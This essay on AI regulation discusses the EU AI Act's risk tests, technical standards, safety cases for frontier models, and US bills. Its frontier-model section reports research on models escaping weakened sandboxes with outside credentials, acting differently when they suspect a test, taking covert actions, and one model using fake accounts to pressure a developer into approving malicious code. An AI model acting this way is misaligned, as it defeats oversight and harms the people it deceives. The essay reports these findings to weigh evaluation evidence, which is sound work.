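The phrase "as far as technically feasible" came from one of the Parliament's amendments. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered it an advantage that the Commission had never interpreted the phrase literally. But a literal reading would be about as strict as the old wording, since a precaution can be technically feasible even if it is ruinously expensive. They expected people to read the phrase together with the Parliament's other amendments, one of which would have had providers weigh precautions against a system's benefits. Lawmakers adopted the phrase but not that amendment.

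At least three interpretations of the final text are possible. Suppose the maker of a tumor program is considering three precautions, and values each missed tumor it prevents at 300,000 euros. (Any such figure is debatable.)

| Precaution | Cost | Missed tumors prevented | Value of preventing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at more hospitals | €1 million | 10 | €3 million |
| Second check of every training label | €2 million | 4 | €1.2 million |
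| New scans from every EU country | €60 million | 1 | €0.3 million |

Under a cost-benefit test, the company has to take a precaution only if it is worth more than it costs, so only the trial is compulsory. Under a test of reasonable practicability, which is well established in British safety law, the company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The second check costs less than twice what it is worth, so the company would probably have to pay for it too. New scans from every country would cost 200 times what they are worth, so the company could refuse them. If only technical feasibility counts, all three are compulsory. A company that could not afford the new scans would have to withdraw the program, and patients would lose whatever benefit it had brought.

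Legal scholars disagree about which test applies. In a 2025 commentary on the Act, David Schneeberger and colleagues argued that changes since the draft had made cost-benefit analysis possible. Other lawyers interpret the article as a version of reasonable practicability. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues that the Act does not let a provider weigh the remaining risk against the system's usefulness, which is a separate question from the cost of precautions. Many people would accept a risk from a program that finds a cancer that doctors usually miss, but not the same risk from a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs.

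The text supports Ebers, because Article 9 does not mention benefits and lawmakers had before them an amendment that did. His opponents can point out that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated purposes, and that Article 9 requires "an appropriate balance" in how providers carry out their duties. Considering usefulness can also make the law stricter. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that even after its maker has taken every feasible precaution, a system may still be too dangerous for the good it does. On that view, even a modest risk might be unacceptable if the system has little benefit.

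Reasonable practicability seems the most defensible reading. The literal reading would bring back the problem that confused the certifiers of medical devices. A pure cost-benefit test works badly for rights, because violations of them cannot be priced like property damage. An employer in the EU cannot justify discriminating against women merely by showing that equal treatment would cost more, and it would be strange if a company that sold hiring software could. But "grossly disproportionate" is no more precise than "acceptable" until courts have decided a number of cases, which they cannot start doing before the duties take effect.

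When such cases do reach court, it will often be because somebody has been harmed, and people judge risks differently once they know what happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than did those who were not told. A provider that sensibly accepted a small risk could therefore appear careless afterwards. A court could guard against this by examining the reasons the provider wrote down when it made the decision. This is another argument against rules that encourage providers to keep those reasons in a separate document.

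Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute have a more basic objection to the word "acceptable". They argue that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, so that a high-risk system that meets the requirements is deemed to carry an acceptable risk and therefore to be trustworthy. They consider this idea of trust simplistic and, after reviewing research on AI in the public sector, doubt that the EU can produce trust this way. Citizens may distrust a system that experts have approved, or trust one that does not deserve it.

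ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many safety standards follow, defines tolerable risk by the current values of society. Under the AI Act, a company makes the first judgment about which risks are tolerable by those values, and the people who will bear the risk need not take part. The city of Amsterdam considered its welfare algorithm acceptable enough to try on real applicants, but the council representing welfare recipients did not. Article 9 has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

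The objection weakens the Act's claim to create trustworthy AI more than the case for its duties. Lawmakers cannot order people to trust a program, and a law that tried to maximize trust might reward companies for good advertising. Requiring companies to find risks, reduce them and record their reasons is useful even if "trustworthy" is too strong a word for the result.

### Where the numbers are supposed to come from

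European product law usually sets general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards, so lawmakers did not expect every provider to work out alone what "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean. For example, toys for small children must not contain parts that a child could choke on, and the corresponding standard describes a small cylinder for testing this. A toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder. Anyone with the cylinder can carry out the test, and toymakers can pass it.

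The European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, to write the standards for AI. Their members are the national standards bodies, which send experts to a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission described the general procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, the organizations develop it, and a review follows. If the EU's Official Journal then cites the standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Companies that choose not to follow it must show in some other way that they comply.

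The committee has taken much longer than planned. The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The preamble of the Digital Omnibus cites the delay as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

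The Omnibus therefore postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for listed sensitive uses will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. This gave companies more time to find out what the three softened phrases about data, overseers and risk require, but the Omnibus did not change the phrases themselves.

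Postponing the duties was probably better than enforcing them when nobody could interpret them with confidence. But until the new dates, an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. Lawmakers would also be tempted to delay the duties further if the standards were late again.

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the requested standards, EN 18286, and were still developing the rest. EN 18286 covers quality management systems for AI providers and corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have written procedures for tasks such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. A company that follows the standard should be able to show who approved a tumor-detection program, which tests were done before approval and what happened to complaints, but the standard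 does not specify how many tumors the program may miss.

EN 18286 is a quality management standard that applies to the organization rather than to its products. Outside auditors can check a company's procedures, so the standard is achievable in a way that "acceptable risk" is not. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice a defective product, but a company that follows them can still sell a bad program.

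### Can a standard contain the missing thresholds?

The unpublished standards cover subjects closer to the system itself, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but they may still contain few thresholds. A general standard on risk management has to apply to programs that grade exams, screen welfare claims and help run water supplies, and no single error rate would suit them all. It will more likely describe how a provider should choose and justify a threshold. The standards committee would then be returning to the provider a decision that the legislature had left to the committee.

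Fairness is especially difficult to standardize. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the French engineering school Télécom Paris have warned that a standard that prescribed one measure of fairness might work in some situations but not others. As the COMPAS dispute showed, requiring equal accuracy for two groups could make their error rates unequal. If the standard instead offered a list of acceptable measures, a company could calculate them all and report the one its program did best on.

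Standards can do more where the task is narrow. Experts could agree on how to test programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms: how many scans to use, from how many hospitals, and how to establish the right answers. They could perhaps also agree on a minimum detection rate, since they know how well radiologists do. The result would be much closer to the toy cylinder. But each type of product would need its own standard, and the committee has had trouble finishing the general ones.

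### Engineers and rights

If standards do contain thresholds, the experts who write them will decide how much discrimination or invasion of privacy people have to put up with. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or the political legitimacy for this. Their committees consist mostly of people from the technology industry, have little experience with human rights, and give others little opportunity to take part. Few charities can pay someone to attend technical meetings for several years, and those that do may have no vote.

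Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt described three ways in which the committees could handle such questions. They could answer the questions themselves, which would be undemocratic. They could write down whatever consensus already exists, which might be wrong and would leave the hardest choices to developers. The third option, which Laux and colleagues prefer, is to require every provider to run certain tests and publish the results, so that the people who buy a system or are affected by it can judge it. This would help a hospital, which can compare two tumor programs and choose the better one. It would be less useful to a job applicant, who can read that a program favors men but cannot make the employer use another.

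The public also has trouble following the committees' work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to help outsiders keep up, says that all ongoing standardization projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Finished standards usually cost money. In March 2024, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about toy safety standards that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. The ruling does not help people who want to influence a standard while the committee is still writing it.

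In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's part in this standard-setting. The group had reported earlier that year that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, about what the Commission does to keep the process open to the public and to a wide range of participants. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25, 2026. It found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps, but called for more openness in standard-setting.

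That outcome clears the Commission of breaking its administrative duties, but it does not settle whether private committees should make these decisions. Their role can be defended because legislators rarely know how to measure the accuracy of a face recognition system, and a threshold that no laboratory can test is useless. The Commission also asked the standards bodies to involve civil society and experts on fundamental rights, and it can write detailed rules, called common specifications, if the standards arrive late or do not adequately cover those rights.

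It would make sense for standards committees to settle the questions that engineers can answer, such as how to measure the gap between two groups' error rates, and for elected officials to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The Act does not divide the work so clearly. Legislators could agree that risks should be acceptable much more easily than they could have agreed on a number, and the Commission, the committees and the companies have been passing the choice of a number to one another ever since.

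By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of compliance.

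## What can be shown about the most capable models?

The code of practice covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These are harder to test than any program for ranking applicants or finding tumors because their developers can't list their uses in advance, learn about some of their abilities only after training, and can't be sure that the models behave in a test as they would outside it.

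### Why frontier models are the hardest case

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how people used these models before their November release. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The model helped engineers with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems about black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. No trial could resemble all of these uses, so developers also test for particular dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

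A frontier model's abilities also come out of training without developers choosing each one, so people have to find them afterward. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a language model called PaLM a few worked examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answers. The share of school math problems it solved rose from 18 to 57 percent, though the model itself had not changed. Anyone who had tested PaLM without such examples would have badly underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

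Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made mistakes on a more open-ended task. That judgment is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a clear failure on a hard test would be.

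Models that recognize tests make all of this evidence harder to interpret. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found in February that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It also found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use, and that evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is limited.

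### Claims, arguments and evidence

When developers can't measure a risk directly, they can try to argue that it is small. The usual form for this is a safety case, which Waymo uses for its cars. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them, usually through several smaller claims. Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. The argument might depend on five smaller claims:

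- Experts have identified the steps at which an attacker would need help.
- The developer's tests cover those steps.
- The model did as well as it could in the tests.
- Its best results were too poor to help an attacker much.
- Nobody will make the model much more capable after its release.

Test scores are evidence for the fourth claim, but they say little about the first or the fifth. If any of the five is false, the argument fails. Suppose the developer is 95 percent confident in each claim, and the claims are independent. The chance that all five are true is then 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Longer arguments lose more:

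| Number of claims | Confidence in the whole, at 95% each | Confidence in the whole, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

The chance that all five claims are true is between 75 and 95 percent, whether or not the claims are independent. It would be 95 percent only if the claims were always true or false together.

A confidence of 77 percent in the argument measures how much the case for safety has shown, which is what matters for assurance. It doesn't mean there is a 23 percent chance of disaster. If the tests missed a step, the developer has lost its reason for thinking the model safe, but the model may still be safe.

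A developer can recover some confidence by adding a second argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 77 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is about 95 percent. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer could combine. The developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

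The argument from inability is the simplest, but it gets weaker as models improve, and METR's difficulty with Mythos 5 suggests that it is already hard to make for some abilities. The other arguments may also not be fully independent of it. When a developer uses the same tests to argue that a model lacks an ability and that it behaves well, both arguments are weaker if the model recognizes those tests.

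### How confident can a safety case be?

Researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves, with limited success. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques and showed that they can give implausible results. They also found little evidence that working safety engineers would get reliable results from any of the techniques, and recommended further validation before using them to approve a critical system.

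In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied the idea to an argument that a frontier AI model was unable to help with cyberattacks, and tried to estimate how confident a reader should be in its conclusion. They found it difficult to give a number, but trying to do so could improve the argument by exposing weak points. One of their methods was to have a panel of language models estimate how much confidence each of the argument's most basic claims deserved. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but it can't make them accurate if the models share misconceptions. Because nobody has a reliable way to arrive at the 95 percent figures, the 77 percent in the example is best read as showing how quickly doubts add up.

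A safety case can also go wrong because the people writing it already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe after 30 years of service, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. An AI company that has spent a fortune training a model has at least as strong a motive to find it safe.

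OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks companies should already have to produce some structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it acknowledges that this documentation is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI added safety cases to its own process and began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

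### A risk rated "low"

Anthropic has published an argument of this kind in some detail. The first part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of its eight main claims are that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present in all of its behavior and that Anthropic has failed to notice, and that if one did, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

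Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Two of these support only "somewhat unlikely" and the other two "unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion than any one does alone. If the odds of a hidden problem start out even and each line halves them, they fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 percent. If the four lines mostly repeated the same evidence, though, the odds would fall only to about 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Experience with earlier models presumably depends in part on their test results, so it overlaps with the fourth line.

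The wording also leaves room for disagreement about the result. Suppose "very unlikely" meant a 5 percent chance that a model had a severe hidden problem, and "somewhat likely" meant a 60 percent chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of a severe hidden problem that the safeguards would not contain would then be 2 percent. Many people would not call that low if the possible harm is a catastrophe. The wording is also consistent with a smaller chance, which they might call low.

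Anthropic raised its overall risk rating during 2026. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic rated alignment risk as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, raised the rating for risk of catastrophic harm to low, citing greater uncertainty after models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating, but the change also suggests that "very low" was more confident than the evidence justified.

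The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these documents, tentatively agrees that Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk is low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he describes Anthropic's risk assessments in general as "ultimately a function of vibes". The company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but for biological risks he wants to know what score would have changed the decision. Without that threshold, an outsider who checks the scores still can't tell whether they justify the rating.

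### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. The evidence included tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

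Three weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This complicates the earlier result, because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will be better than its behavior in real use.

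The two figures come from different tests and can't simply be combined, but a hypothetical example shows how much a model's failure rate could differ when it doesn't flag a trial as a possible test. Suppose a model fails 31 of 1,000 trials, or 3.1 percent, and flags 960 of them as possible tests. Its failure rate in the other 40 could be anywhere from zero, if none of the failures occurred there, to 78 percent, if all 31 did.

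Even if a tester could tell when the model suspected it was being tested, few trials would be useful. By the rule of three, it takes about 97 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 3.1 percent. If only 4 percent of trials raise no suspicion, the tester would have to run about 2,400 to get 97 useful ones.

At least some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained a model called o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model often reasoned that it might be in a test, and their experiments showed that this suspicion reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

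Test awareness probably doesn't explain all of Mythos 5.2's improvement. Mythos 5 also recognized tests at a significant rate, according to its system card from Anthropic, and still failed in 39 percent of the sandbox scenarios. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), gives a more detailed comparison. Using interpretability tools on transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found that awareness of a test seemed to shape something the model did in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. Yet Opus 5.5 failed the sandbox test about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 did, in 3.3 percent of scenarios. If awareness were the main reason for the low failure rates, the less aware model should probably have failed more often.

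The 43 and 96 percent figures also measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. If it always did so, recognizing tests would not matter. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but offers little estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changes behavior.

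A model that believes it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use, because it might take risks with people it thinks are simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to count bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

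Good behavior in a test should be interpreted more cautiously than bad behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognize evaluations.

Developers could do more to separate these explanations. They can weaken the internal patterns that represent a model's awareness of being tested, then run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehavior increased in some tests. Developers can also build tests from records of real work, which are harder for a model to distinguish from actual use. Until such results are available for Mythos 5.2, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is good evidence that Anthropic fixed something,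 but much weaker evidence that the model would break the rules only about 3 percent of the time when it didn't suspect a test.

### Outside evaluators

A developer's safety case would be more convincing if outsiders could check it, but they mostly depend on the developer for access. For its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR used the model through the ordinary programming interface and relied on a questionnaire, an interview and other information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers and, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR received no payment and approved the final text, although Anthropic could review and edit it first. Disclosing these conditions was right, but a review conducted under them falls well short of an independent audit.

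Outside evaluators have been gaining better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

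Auditors with full access would still lack agreed methods. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress in AI has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". AISI wants to help the industry develop better practices, which could later become formal standards, but does not propose to make them compulsory. Outside auditors could catch a developer that ignored its own test results, but they would have about as much trouble as the developer in telling whether a model that suspects a test is behaving naturally.

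### What the EU Code of Practice asks

In Europe, a developer has to make this judgment before release. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, those large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

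The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each one, the company must define levels of risk in measurable terms, decide which are acceptable, and justify its choice. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report, close to a safety case though not called one, that explains why it judges the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

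As with high-risk systems, the provider makes the first judgment about what is acceptable. But unlike Article 9, the code also requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the provider's tests. Suppose a company would accept a model that broke out of a weakened sandbox in up to 5 percent of trials. Without a margin, a model that did so in 3 percent would pass. If the company thought the true rate might be ten times higher because the model could recognize tests, it would need a test result of no more than 0.5 percent, and the same model would fail. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so the company decides how much weight to give a finding like AISI's, unless the AI Office objects.

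The code also covers who inside the company makes these decisions. It requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, interprets this requirement. Dividing the responsibilities is worthwhile if it stops the manager who wants to release a model from also vouching for its safety. Like the procedures in EN 18286, the division is easy to inspect because it requires only names, budgets and reporting lines.

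### Three American proposals

The United States has no comparable law, but three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They imply different answers about who has to prove what.

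| Bill | Who tests the model | What can stop its release | Who mainly has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Lack of government approval | The developer, for safety |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision that the model is unacceptably dangerous | The developer for the standards, the government for other dangers |
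| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | A government decision to block it | The government, for danger |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which relied on risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, whereas none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

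The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models. American drug law shifted this burden from the government to drug companies. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the agency's approval before a new drug can be sold.

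Suppose a regulator's only evidence is a 3.1 percent failure rate in a sandbox test and a report that the model usually suspects it is being tested. Neither finding shows that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. If the regulator has to show danger, it would probably have to allow the release. If the developer has to show safety, the regulator could refuse.

Requiring developers to show safety is the more cautious rule, but they have no agreed method for doing so, as drug companies do with clinical trials. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a patient's body in a trial. Without a comparable method, a licensing agency would have to refuse nearly every frontier model or approve them on judgment, much as companies do now, though its officials would at least have no financial interest in the release. Refusing a model that can find software flaws or solve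 problems in physics would also deprive many people of a useful tool.

The SAFE AI Act deals with this partly by having the government set the standards and do the testing. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability doesn't require predicting how a model will behave, because a court would consider what the model did, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so regulators would probably be writing standards for models that do not yet exist.

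## How should guidelines treat a goal that cannot yet be assured?

Long before AI, regulators had to write rules for things nobody yet knew how to do, such as making a car with clean exhaust. Such a rule can fail because it requires the impossible or too little to change anything.

Lon Fuller, who distinguished duties from aspirations, compared a lawmaker who demands the impossible with a teacher who deliberately sets pupils more than they can do. The teacher can praise a pupil who gets halfway, but an official enforcing an impossible law must either punish people who could not have obeyed it, which is unjust, or ignore the violation, which teaches people to disregard the law.

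Officials may also enforce a law against only some of the people who break it. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller imagines a lawmaker who wants to stop ruinous gambling but can't define it, and is tempted to ban all gambling and let prosecutors decide which gamblers are harmless. He warned that this "selective enforcement" was dangerous and already widespread. A law requiring full explanations of every medical AI system would work similarly, because most hospitals using these systems would break it and the regulator would choose which ones to fine.

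*Protecting Consumers from the Rule of Law* (2025), a post on the Canadian legal blog Double Aspect, uses two recent Canadian cases to argue that Fuller's ban on impossible laws needs stating. Both cases involved consumer protection laws that require companies to disclose information. Such laws are popular, as are demands for explainable AI.

A duty to explain outputs "as far as possible" can fail in the opposite way. A hospital could say that no explanation is possible and do nothing, just as a company can now meet the AI Act's literacy duty with a course that teaches its staff very little.

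Regulators in other fields have found at least seven ways to write a rule between these extremes. Using one example for all of them makes them easier to compare.

### A triage program

Suppose a hospital wants a program to sort patients as they arrive at its emergency department. The program reads the nurse's notes and measurements such as pulse and temperature, then marks each patient as urgent or able to wait. Its maker has tested it on a year of the hospital's records, covering 50,000 patients, and compared its decisions with those the nurses made at the time. Doctors later judged that 2,000 of these patients had needed urgent treatment.

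| | Program | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed, out of 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Urgent patients under five missed, out of 60 | 6 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Patients marked urgent who could have waited | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The program's overall miss rate is fairly well known. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 3.2 and 5 percent, but for small children the range is about 4 to 20 percent. Nobody can explain why the program marks a particular patient as able to wait.

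### Reduce risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

The best-known test in British safety law comes from the case of a miner named Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law at the time gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. According to the case summary in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. In 1949 the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and was excused only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

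*ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how inspectors test whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Most cases are less clear, and inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with recognized good practice. Where a new technology has none, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The larger the risk, the more a company has to spend relative to the benefit. In evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that costs could exceed benefits by a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

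Britain still uses the test, which became the basis of its main workplace safety law in 1974. That year 651 employees died at work, compared with 124 workers, including the self-employed, in 2024–25. The decline of mining and heavy industry accounts for part of the fall. The European Commission argued in court that the test was too lenient for EU law, and lost in 2007. That ruling concerned workplaces, but it suggests that European law can accommodate a limit based on cost, even though the Commission's attempt to keep costs out of risk decisions for medical devices had confused the people who certify the devices.

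The hospital could have a nurse recheck each of the 43,080 patients the triage program marks as able to wait. At two minutes each, this would take about 1,440 hours a year. If an hour costs £40 and the nurses catch half of the 80 missed patients, the hospital pays about £1,400 for each one caught. No court would call that grossly disproportionate, so the recheck would be compulsory.

Explanations, by contrast, count under this test only if they reduce harm. The hospital would not have to switch to an explainable program that missed more of the urgent patients, nor would it have to tell a patient who asked why she had waited four hours.

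The main objection to using this test for AI is that the risk is hard to estimate. The hospital has figures for missed patients, but a developer has none for the chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Harm to rights is hard to estimate too. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, acknowledges this but interprets the Act as a version of the British approach, with banned uses in the intolerable zone and high-risk systems in the zone where providers must keep reducing risk.

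The legal basis is also weaker than the test's long use suggests. HSE acknowledges that courts have given little guidance on what the test requires. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the British safety magazine SHP, notes that Edwards was a compensation claim rather than a criminal case, and predates the 1974 law that HSE uses it to interpret. The article also reports that Lord Mance, giving the lead judgment in a later case about factory noise, criticized the requirement of gross disproportion, which he thought added something that was not in the wording of the statute.

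### Match a competent human

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different kind of test for self-driving cars. The government must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorized cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall. The Act also makes a company answerable for how each authorized car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives.

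The result depends heavily on which human the system is compared with. The average driver's record includes crashes caused by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a self-driving car could beat the average and still drive worse than most sober adults. Suppose the nurses in the triage example missed 6 percent of urgent patients overall but only 3.5 percent when they were rested and had enough time. The program, at 4 percent, would beat the average nurse but fall short of a careful and competent one.

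A hospital that is always short of nurses might reasonably object that its patients will not get a rested nurse. The Act's two aims separate the quality of the machine from whether people are safer with it than without it. The program would meet the second aim and fail the first.

One advantage of this kind of rule is that nobody has to explain how the machine works, and nobody can fully explain how a competent driver drives either. The rule also doesn't require perfection, and regulators can raise the standard as they learn more about how well people perform. It works best for accuracy, where records of human performance exist.

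But a machine can match people on average and still do worse for one group. The program appears to miss twice as many urgent cases among small children as the nurses do, though with only 60 cases the difference could easily be chance. A rule applied to each group separately would not yet let the hospital use the program on small children. Comparing machines with people is also of little use for tasks that no human performs, such as answering millions of people's questions at once. And it can leave regulators too easily satisfied, because a machine that matched people could perhaps be made ten times safer at little cost.

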